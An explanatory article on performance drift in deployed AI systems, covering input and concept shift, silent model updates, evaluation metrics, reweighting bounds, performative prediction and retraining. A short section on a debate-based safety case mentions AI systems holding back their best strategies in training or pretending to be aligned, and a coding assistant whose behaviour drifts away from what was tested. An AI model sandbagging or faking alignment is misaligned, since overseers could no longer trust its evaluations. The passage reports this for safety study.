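# Performance drift in deployed AI systems and robustness to how they are evaluated

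## What can change between one deployment period and the next

Performance drift is a change over time in how an AI system behaves, or in how well it does its job, after its release. Developers usually test a system before release and then leave it running for months or years. During that time, users ask for different things, the facts the system relies on go out of date, and the supplier may revise it, so test results from spring can be unreliable by autumn. Engineers saw this problem in fraud detection and hospital risk scores well before they saw it in chatbots. Drift is harder to track in services built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because the companies that run these models change them while customers are using them.

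Common terminology for measuring AI systems after release is still at an early stage, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Drift" covers any change in measured behaviour or performance, whatever the cause, and most of the difficulty is in telling those causes apart.

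### Deployment windows and outcome maps

Suppose an online shop evaluates a customer-support assistant in spring, likes the result, and relies on the assistant in autumn. Spring and autumn are two deployment windows, which are periods of use over which the company measures outcomes together. A window could also be a month or the life of one model version. A window's outcome map is the relation, during that window, between what the assistant does and what happens as a result, such as a customer getting the right refund or phoning to complain.

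Let x be a case (a customer with a question), y the assistant's response, and u_t(x, y) the value of the result when the assistant gives that response to that case in window t. The average outcome in the window is

J_t = E[u_t(x, y)]

where E stands for the average over the cases that arrive and the responses the assistant gives. If u_t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, J_t is plain accuracy. It could equally be money saved. Written out, with p_t(x) for the share of traffic that case x makes up and π_t(y | x) for the probability that the assistant answers x with y, the average is

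J_t = Σ_x p_t(x) Σ_y π_t(y | x) u_t(x, y)

and each of its three factors can move between spring and autumn.

A distribution shift is any difference between a system's training or evaluation data and the data it receives in use. In an input shift, only p_t changes, so different cases arrive but the right response to each stays the same. For example, more people ask about late parcels before Christmas. Researchers mostly call an input shift a "covariate shift", and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) gives "virtual drift" as a synonym.

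Input shifts can be narrow. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a hospital where the patients stay the same but doctors order a certain blood test less often, which can make a diagnostic model that relies on the test unsafe. The shop's equivalent would be a new contact form that no longer asks for an order number. The paper also notes that an evaluator can reweight events in a dataset, but can't learn anything reliable from emergency department data about events that occur only in intensive care.

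Concept shift changes the right response to the same case, or the result that follows from it, so it enters through u_t. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the answer "You have 30 days" becomes wrong even though the question hasn't changed. For facts about the world, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing the recorded answer at the model's training cutoff with the recorded answer today. If the two differ, the fact has drifted, whether or not the model ever learned it. The comparison also separates errors that look alike to a user. A model may name an officeholder who left after the cutoff or one who had already left by then, and only the first answer was ever right while the model was deployed. Deployment can itself cause concept shift, as *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows for predictors that influence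 the decisions they are meant to inform. This feedback has its own mathematical theory.

A model update changes π_t. The term covers any change the provider makes to the served system, including the weights (the numbers that training sets), the system prompt (standing instructions that the customer does not see), filters, routing between models, and serving software. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates "version drift", in which the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it is delivered, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes that model. Providers can make such changes without altering the address to which the shop's software sends requests, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), and the shop may first notice when the assistant refuses requests it used to handle or returns output that other software cannot read. A silent update is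 a model update that affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly disclosed with a version and date. The shop can also cause changes itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists edited prompt templates and revised help documents among the causes, and these need not leave a trace in the surrounding application's code.

The last source of change is user adaptation, in which people prompt, trust, check or exploit a system differently because they have used it. This can change both p_t and u_t in the formula. Customers who learn that a certain phrase gets them a voucher will use it, which changes p_t. If customers stop checking the assistant's answers, they will act on a wrong one that they would have caught in spring, so the same mistake does more damage and u_t changes. Parts of user adaptation are also called "prompt drift" (in the taxonomy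 just mentioned) and "interpretive drift" (a workshop participant's phrase, quoted by Rao and colleagues).

### One model, two deployments

The responses in π_t depend on more than the language model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface, tools) and C the context, meaning the users, the type of task and the human oversight.

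In their clinical example, two deployments use the same model to support medical decisions. Deployment A passes each query straight to the model and returns its first response. Deployment B requires the model to ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, A answers the question as asked, while B gets the missing details before answering.

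A and B have the same M, so any test of M alone must give them the same score, and nobody can tell from that score which of the two behaviours a patient will meet. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. Deployed behaviour is non-identifiable from model-level tests unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference. The clinical case is invented, but one such pair of deployments is enough for the argument. The argument does not establish how large the differences usually are.

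Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small experiment with three models and four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. Two outside coders, who did not know which scaffold had produced each transcript, scored from 0 to 2 how well each response helped a user to verify it. A prompt that explicitly asked for verification support raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every scaffold. With roughly 15 transcripts for each pairing of model and scaffold, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. The prompt also asked for the quality that the coders were scoring, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of everyday prompt edits. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a scaffold tested on one model will work on its successor, which matters to a company whose supplier replaces the model but leaves the scaffold unchanged.

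Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that companies already measure deployed systems directly, through usage logs and trials that show different versions to different users. But they argue that clicks, retention and completed tasks track the company's goals and can miss the user's, such as being able to check an answer. For studying drift, the logs still have an advantage over benchmarks because they come from the scaffolding and customers of the deployment period being studied.

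### Splitting a loss between its causes

Suppose that in spring 80% of the questions the assistant receives are routine ("Where is my parcel?") and 20% are hard (a disputed refund on an order that came in two shipments). The assistant answers 95% of the routine questions correctly and 60% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%.

By autumn, half the questions are hard. Accuracy falls to 0.50 × 95 + 0.50 × 60 = 77.5%, although the assistant is as good as before at each type of question and would get the same score on the spring test. If the refund rules have also changed and accuracy on hard questions drops to 50%, overall accuracy is 72.5%.

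| Situation | Routine / hard traffic | Accuracy on routine | Accuracy on hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80 / 20 | 95% | 60% | 88.0% |
| Only the mix changes | 50 / 50 | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Only hard accuracy changes | 80 / 20 | 95% | 50% | 86.0% |
| Both change | 50 / 50 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Updated model, new mix | 50 / 50 | 96% | 65% | 80.5% |
| Updated model, old mix | 80 / 20 | 96% | 65% | 89.8% |

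The assistant's overall accuracy fell by 15.5 points, but how much of that is due to harder traffic depends on which change is counted first. If the change in mix is counted first, it accounts for 10.5 points and the drop in accuracy on hard questions accounts for 5. If the drop in accuracy is counted first, while hard questions are still only a fifth of traffic, it accounts for 2 points and the change in mix accounts for 13.5. The mix therefore accounts for 68% or 87% of the loss, and neither order is the right one. The 3-point difference arises only because both changes happened, and it equals the 30-percentage-point increase in hard questions multiplied by the 10-point fall in accuracy on them.

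Published methods divide the loss by convention. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) evaluates the change in inputs at the old error rates and the change in outcomes on the new inputs, which here attributes 10.5 points to traffic and 5 to accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) moves from the old inputs to an intermediate distribution, changes the outcomes there, and then moves to the new inputs. With an intermediate mix of 65/35, the shop's loss would split into 12 points for traffic and 3.5 for accuracy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses rates of change instead. Over a short enough interval, the product term is negligible and the order of the changes stops mattering, but the interval between spring and autumn is too long for this.

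Tracking the parts of performance separately is often more useful than dividing up the total. For programs that sort cases into two classes, Prati and de Faria prove that the share of each class the program gets right does not depend on how common the classes are, whereas overall accuracy does unless the two shares are equal. They also ran tests on synthetic data and four real datasets. Alarms that tracked the overall error rate raised excess false alarms when only the class proportions changed, but an alarm that tracked the classes separately did not.

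The groups have to be fine enough, though. In a three-class example from the same paper, the share of cases outside class A that a program correctly keeps out of A falls from 87.5% to about 81%, only because the proportions of the other two classes have changed. Similarly, the questions in the shop's "hard" group could get harder, and this input shift would look like a loss of skill.

If the supplier then released an update that raised accuracy to 96% on routine questions and 65% on hard ones, the total under the autumn mix would be 80.5%. The dashboard would show a score 7.5 points lower than in spring, even though the new model is better on both kinds of question. Conversely, a worse model, with 94% on routine questions and 55% on hard ones, would score 90.1%, higher than in spring, if only a tenth of the questions were hard.

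Averages also conceal how many individual answers an update has changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes counting the share of requests on which two successive versions produce different outcomes:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where t and t+1 number the versions and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the customer to a person. If the shop records only right and wrong, a rise from 95% to 96% on routine questions is compatible with any value from 1% to 9%, since the new errors may fall on the old ones or on questions that the old version got right. A high value is not a failure in itself. It identifies the requests that somebody should look at. The count misses changes in what an answer says when the type of outcome stays the same.

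### Evaluation descriptions and realisations

So far "correct" has had a settled meaning. In practice somebody has to give it one. An evaluation description is the statement of what is to be measured, and it leaves details such as prompts, graders, users and dates open. "Resolves customers' problems" is an evaluation description. An evaluation realisation is one concrete way of filling in those details and carrying the evaluation out. At least four are in use for this description:

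1. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, goes by what the customer does. A conversation with its Fin assistant counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. A frustrated customer who just leaves therefore counts, as Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, explains, though Intercom deducts the resolution if that customer returns to the same conversation for help.
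2. Zendesk, another seller of such software, has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the assistant satisfactorily resolved the request without a human agent.
3. τ-bench, a public benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, uses a language model to play the customer. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) sets out, the assistant passes a task if the shop's or airline's database ends in exactly the one correct state and the replies contain the required information, which a program checks by matching text.
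4. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) keeps the assistant and the scoring rule of τ-bench but puts real people in the customer's place, and also surveys them afterwards on how the assistant did.

Scoring rules can disagree about the same behaviour. A customer might ask for a refund after the deadline, be told correctly that none is due, and demand to speak to a person. Under Intercom's rule, this would not count as a resolution, but an assistant in τ-bench would pass if it left the database unchanged and gave the required explanation. Experiments are needed to measure how much such choices change scores in practice.

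A company can also change how it calculates a metric midway, and the result resembles drift. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the company's automated resolution rate previously counted only "verified" conversations, where additional signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome. From 18 May 2026, it also counts "contained" conversations, which the assistant handled without human involvement or follow-up. If 40 of 100 conversations are verified, 25 are contained and 35 are neither, the reported rate rises from 40% to 65% overnight with no change in the assistant's behaviour. Zendesk told customers to expect an increase and relabelled up to two years of past conversations so that its charts stay consistent, but a figure that a customer copied into a report before the change is no longer comparable with those charts.

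How an evaluation is run matters as much as how it is specified, because the software that runs it, usually called a harness, affects the score. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes an example involving τ-bench, whose scoring function reset the database to the reference solution and left it there. Chen's own harness scored each session after it had ended, so it read the reference solution and credited it to the assistant. Replaying 4,320 sessions against a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which assistant ranked first.

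"Evaluation description" and "evaluation realisation" are working terms, and papers use others. Chen uses "harness configurations". *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026), which studies ways of explaining what image classifiers respond to, defines an "evaluation configuration" as a choice of explanation method, reference annotation, metric, metric variant and threshold. This includes the method under test (the explanation method), which an evaluation realisation leaves out.

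Three more terms describe the choice that follows an evaluation. The plausible set contains the evaluation realisations that a decision-maker takes seriously. Regret is how far a behaviour falls short of the best available behaviour under the same realisation. Suppose the shop is choosing between two system prompts. Prompt A resolves 80% of conversations by the customer-leaves rule and 55% according to a language-model grader, while prompt B resolves 74% and 68%. A's regret is 0 under the customer-leaves rule and 13 points under the grader, and B's is 6 points and 0. Robust selection means choosing the behaviour that does acceptably well across the plausible set, which is probably B here, though decision rules differ on what counts as acceptable. A description leaves dates open, among other details, so the plausible set can include an autumn in which half the questions are hard, but only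 if someone considered that possibility in spring.

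## Mathematical results on when past performance predicts future performance

If only the mix of questions changes between spring and autumn, the size of that change limits how far the shop assistant's accuracy can fall. If the right answers also change, knowing how the questions changed is not enough to set a limit. Much of the theory of drift is about what else a company must know or assume before it can use a score from one deployment window to estimate the score in another.

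### When only the inputs change

Let p(x) be the share of spring traffic that case x makes up, q(x) its share in autumn, and a(x) the assistant's average score on that case, from 0 to 1. In an input shift a(x) stays the same, so the average score changes by

J_autumn − J_spring = Σ_x [q(x) − p(x)] a(x)

The total variation distance between the two mixes is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|

This is the share of traffic that would have to move from one case to another to turn the spring mix into the autumn mix. It runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common, as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out. The cases that become rarer lose a combined share of TV(p, q), and the cases that become more common gain the same amount. At worst, the assistant scored 1 on everything that went away and scores 0 on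 everything that replaced it. Hence

|J_autumn − J_spring| ≤ TV(p, q)

If the distance is 0.1, accuracy of 90% therefore cannot fall below 80%. Some papers, including *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025), leave out the factor of ½, so the distance between the same two mixes would be 0.2 under their definition.

The shop's shift from 80% routine questions to 50% is a distance of 0.3, which allows a loss of up to 30 points. The actual loss was 10.5 points (0.3 × 35), because the assistant is only 35 points worse on hard questions than on routine ones.

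The distance depends on how finely the shop divides its cases. If it uses two broad groups, the distance won't reflect changes within each group. If it counts every distinct message as its own case, hardly any autumn message will have appeared in spring, so the distance will be close to 1 and any score will be consistent with the bound. *TRACE* (2026), which bounds the change in a fixed model's error between two datasets, instead uses the earth mover's distance (also called Wasserstein-1), the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one dataset into the other. A slightly reworded question therefore counts as a small change. The method requires the model's average error to vary gradually between similar inputs, which it may not do. For example, a refund request on day 14 looks almost the same as one on day 15, but the right answers are opposite.

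### Reweighting old results

When the inputs have changed, an evaluator can also correct the old score. The usual method, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000, gives each old case the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

In autumn the shop can count routine and hard questions without grading any answers. Each routine conversation from spring gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each hard one gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The reweighted spring accuracy is 0.8 × 0.625 × 95% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 60% = 77.5%, which is the correct autumn figure if only the mix of questions has changed.

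Reweighting cannot help with cases absent from the old window, as Subbaswamy and colleagues noted for intensive care, because p(x) is zero for those cases. If the shop starts selling electric bicycles in summer, its spring records contain no answers about battery faults. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the old data do not constrain the right answers to such cases at all, so an existing bound that compares old and new answers is undefined there. Suppose a tenth of autumn traffic is about electric bicycles and the assistant gets 77.5% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy could be anything from 69.75% to 79.75%, and more spring data would not narrow that range.

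Cases that are very rare in the past data can also make the estimate unreliable. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) distinguishes an undefined ratio from one that exists but can grow without limit. A type of question that made up 0.2% of spring traffic and makes up 20% of autumn traffic gets a weight of 100. About two of 1,000 graded spring conversations would be of this type, and they would determine a fifth of the estimate. If the assistant happened to get one of the two wrong, the estimate would drop by ten percentage points.

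Weights learned from samples can be badly wrong even when the total variation distance is small. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows this by constructing cases in which the distance stays roughly constant while the largest weight grows without limit. If a tenth of autumn traffic moved to one obscure product, the ten-point bound would still hold, but the reweighted score could be useless.

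One compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls the weights towards 1. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), a smaller λ reduces the variance that large weights add, but corrects less of the shift. With λ = ½, and the weights rescaled to average 1, the shop's estimate would be 83.3%, roughly halfway between the uncorrected 88% and the correct 77.5%.

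All of this assumes that the answers have stayed the same, but in practice a change in inputs may explain only part of a difference in results. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined how well effects estimated at one site carry over to others, and found that adjusting for observed differences in inputs did not account for the differences in results. The size of the input shift did help predict the size of the remaining shift. The paper compared sites, so it is only indirect evidence about change over time.

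### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal concept shift

Suppose a monitoring program reads only the questions that customers ask in autumn and raises an alarm according to some rule. Consider two possible autumns in which customers ask the same questions equally often. In one, the return period is still 30 days, and in the other, the shop has cut it to 14. The program receives the same data in both, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm. A rule that catches the change 90% of the time must therefore also raise an alarm 90% of the time when nothing has changed.

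Adding the assistant's replies to the log makes no difference, since an unchanged assistant gives the same replies to the same questions. Its confidence scores don't help either. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for programs that rank company shares, no summary of the predicted errors can detect a change better than chance when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) ran the corresponding test in two domains and found exactly zero change in every indicator, as the mathematics requires.

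The argument applies only when the inputs stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector can pick up a mixed shift, in which inputs and answers change together. For example, customers might start quoting the new 14-day rule in their messages. The shop would then learn from an alarm that its traffic had changed, but not how many of the assistant's answers had become wrong.

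For that, somebody has to grade recent answers. A random sample of 100 has a standard error of about 3 points when accuracy is near 88%, which is enough to notice a fall to 72.5% but not a fall to 86%. The earlier bound also needs a second term:

|J_autumn − J_spring| ≤ TV(p, q) + E_q|a_autumn(x) − a_spring(x)|

where E_q is the average over autumn traffic. If questions about the return deadline make up 5% of autumn traffic and the assistant goes from always right to always wrong on them, this term is 5 points. Unlabelled data can help to estimate the first term but put no limit on the second.

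### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a theory of this feedback around a distribution map D. For a model with parameters θ (the numbers set during training), D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying that model.

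The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. A small ε means that changing the model has little effect on the data.

Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, or penalty for error, of model θ on a data point Z. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself:

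θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better after its own deployment:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Here argmin means the value of θ that minimizes the expression. The first formula evaluates every model on the same data, while the second evaluates each model on its own data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model forecasts ½ + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the actual rate. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its forecast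 moves the chance of heads further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected after deployment give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists. A company that checks its system only against current data could therefore see it pass every month and never discover that a better model exists.

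#### When retraining settles down

The common response to drift is to retrain on the latest data, deploy the result and repeat:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards as θ moves away from its best value, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change as the data or θ changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

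Suppose a shop predicts weekly demand for a product with a single number θ, and deploying the prediction moves average demand to 10 + εθ, perhaps because the shop advertises products that it expects to sell. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for the latest data is their average, so

θ_{t+1} = 10 + εθ_t

For this loss γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives predictions of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, which approach 20. At 20 the prediction comes true, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. A stable value still exists at −50, but each round of retraining moves the prediction further from it.

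The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining may also converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who adjust three of their ten recorded features to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones, but only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. The features came from a real credit dataset, but a formula generated the applicants' reactions, so the simulation does not show how large ε is for real borrowers.

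Adding a penalty for large predictions can make retraining converge. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that with a penalty of cθ², retraining in the example converges whenever ε is positive and below 1 + c. With ε = 1.2 and c = 0.5, the prediction approaches 33.3. But a prediction of 33.3 produces an average demand of 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50, so the model stops changing while its prediction is still a third too low. Hardt also shows how to recover the strength of the feedback from three successive models. In the diverging example without a penalty, the first two changes are 10 and 12, and the feedback strength is their ratio, 1.2.

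#### Memory and outside causes

The original theory assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model in March and September must produce the same data distribution, whatever happened in between. User adaptation breaks this assumption, because customers who learn over the summer which phrase gets them a voucher will not behave in September as they did in March. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adopts an extension in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution, so earlier deployments can have lasting effects.

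The original map also leaves out changes that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the two sources:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is data that the model does not influence and α_t is its share in period t. A larger outside share makes convergence easier. If half of the demand in the diverging example came from customers who never see the advertising, and averaged 10, the rule would become θ_{t+1} = 10 + 0.6θ_t and retraining would approach 25. However, the outside data may themselves be moving. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss from retraining, compared with deploying the stable model for each period, grows at most in proportion to the total distance that the stable model travels. Retraining can follow a slow trend, but it fails when the target jumps unpredictably. Hardt's trick of reading off the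 feedback from successive models also stops working, since an outside trend can produce the same changes.

A larger problem with applying these theorems to current AI systems is that the convergence proof needs a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks do not have. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents more broadly, arguing that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster people, institutions and other algorithms adapt and make those patterns obsolete. This is plausible for pricing or booking agents, whose gains come at somebody else's expense. It is less obvious for an assistant that answers questions about parcels. Measuring the size of the effect in either case would require experiments on users.

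### How much old data to use

A company that grades a few answers each week has to decide how many weeks to average. With a short window, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A long window brings in answers from a time when conditions were different. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, bound the error of an average over the latest k periods by the sum of these two effects:

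error ≤ max_j |μ_j − μ_t| + noise(k)

where μ_t is the true average score in the current period and j runs over the k periods in the window. If the true average moves by at most Δ per period, and the company grades one answer in each, the bound behaves like (k − 1)Δ + 1/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor. With Δ = 0.001, this expression is 0.325 for a window of 10 periods, 0.188 for 63 and 0.449 for 400. The best length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the smallest achievable error doubles.

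Since nobody knows Δ in advance, Han and colleagues choose the window from the data:

1. For every k from 1 up to the number of periods on record, average the scores from the latest k periods.
2. For each average, calculate a noise allowance, v√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 8M log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). Here n is the number of scores in the window, v is their standard deviation, M is the range that scores can take and δ is a small tolerated chance of failure.
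3. Compare the average with the average of every shorter window, and subtract both noise allowances from the gap between them. The largest remainder is the estimated bias, or zero if no remainder is positive.
4. Add the estimated bias to the noise allowance, pick the window with the smallest sum and report its average.

Suppose measured accuracy is 78% over the latest week and 87% over the latest twelve weeks, with noise allowances of 6 and 2 points. Subtracting both allowances from the 9-point gap gives an estimated bias of 1 point for the long window. Adding that window's own allowance brings its total to 3, against 6 for the short window, so the method reports 87%. If the shop grades more answers and the allowances fall to 3 and 1, the long window's estimated bias rises to 5 and its total to 6. The short window's total is then 3, so the method switches to 78%. With few graded answers,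 the method can therefore keep reporting an old score for some time after accuracy has really fallen.

Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is at most a logarithmic factor larger than the bound for the best window, a window that could normally be identified only in hindsight. To compare two models, they apply the method to the difference between the models' losses on the same cases. To compare more than two, they run a knockout tournament.

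They tried the tournament on two real datasets. In the first, machine-learning papers from the arXiv preprint server, the share about deep learning changed slowly over 200 weeks, and the task was to choose among five estimates of that share. The average squared error was 0.0024 with the adaptive method, 0.0067 with a one-week window and 0.0017 with the best fixed window, which was 64 weeks. In the second, apartment prices in Dubai changed more abruptly over 192 months. The adaptive method's error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for a four-month window and 0.091 for a 64-month one. The adaptive method was not the best choice on either dataset, but it avoided a bad choice on both and needed no advance information about the kind of drift. The experiments set M to 0, which removes part of the noise allowance, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

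The method estimates current performance. Using that estimate as a forecast for next month also requires assuming that next month will be similar, and no choice of window can account in advance for a new refund policy. The method also doesn't account for seasonal patterns, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, even though last December may be a better guide to this December than November is. How quickly real models lose accuracy is a separate question that requires tests on later data.

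### Whether continued training keeps errors bounded

If evaluations go out of date, a developer could keep training the system while people use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The safety case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in an offline datacentre that the company resets after each run. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a simulated human judge decides which one wins and gets the reward. During deployment the debates continue for every answer and action, and the company retrains the system every k steps with the same reward.

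The claim is that the error rate will then stay below a fixed limit as conditions change. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system would be at most of the order

ρk√T

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The total keeps growing, but the average per decision is of the order ρk/√T, which shrinks. A hundred times as many decisions would cut the average by a factor of ten.

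Buhl and colleagues give a version of the bound for an imperfect objective, which adds a term ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of mistakes that remains after debate training. Per decision, this term is ρε′, which does not shrink however long training continues. They also say that developers do not yet know how to guarantee that a system isn't holding back its best strategies in training, and that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

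The results on feedback show that how the company retrains also matters. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Full retraining on the latest data produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each perfect for the previous round and completely wrong for its own. Retraining more often does not help here, but smaller updates might. Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that the company has configured online training correctly, and resetting the datacentre should weaken this kind of feedback. Debate avoids the undetectability argument because it supplies a fresh label for every answer, but the judge is another weak point, because the labels will be out of date if the facts change and the judge's knowledge does not.

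Buhl and colleagues make an exception for high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do great harm. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous and a low average does not rule one out, because training can correct a mistake only after the system has made it. They write that the argument probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and that using such systems would require separate guarantees against distribution shift and against systems that only pretend to be aligned during training. One of their early ideas is to run the checks on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

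The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that a system that keeps learning is no longer the one evaluators tested. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, and the original test results no longer describe when it refuses. Continuous testing may not solve the problem, because the assistant can also learn from the tests.

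The two arguments assume different rewards. The coding assistant is trained on whether users are pleased, while the research agent is trained on judgments of whether its answers are true, which gives it no direct reason to give in to pressure. But either kind of training controls only what its reward measures. The research agent's error rate could stay low while its willingness to help with dangerous requests changed, and the company would need a separate test to detect that change.

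The Oxford piece, which describes continual learning at scale as still some way off for frontier models, proposes "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested or be evaluated again. It doesn't specify how to measure that distance, but total variation is one candidate. If the total variation distance between the two versions' responses to a fixed set of test prompts is at most 0.02, their average scores on those prompts can differ by at most 2 points out of 100, provided the scoring stays the same. That limit would suit a customer-support assistant better than a system with access to dangerous tools, because a change in 2% of responses could include a rare but very harmful one.

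## Tests of unchanged models on data from later periods

To measure how quickly a model goes out of date, researchers train it on data up to a certain date, freeze it, and test it on later data. They compare the result with a test on unseen cases from the training period. The frozen model treats a given case the same way in both tests, so apart from chance, the scores differ only because the mix of cases or the right answers have changed.

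Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, repeat this for many dates and arrange the results in a grid:

M_ij = performance on data from period j of a model trained on everything up to period i

Cells with i = j hold the scores from each model's own period, and cells with j > i hold the scores on later periods. The model's decay is the average of the first group minus the average of the second.

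### Early benchmarks and later results

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) described how four standard types of model "age" on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. The benchmark paper *Wild-Time* (2022) found large gaps between present and future performance on all six of its tasks. Of the 13 training methods it compared, none of the specialised ones was consistently more robust over time than ordinary training.

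Later work found that the loss depends heavily on the task. Holzinger and Colletti trained models to tell male from female portraits in American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. The best convolutional networks, which process an image by combining small local patterns, scored about 93% on the period they were trained on and 79% on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%. The more accurate networks lost accuracy faster but were still well ahead on average, so fast decay alone is a poor reason to reject a model. Their lead disappeared only on the most distant years.

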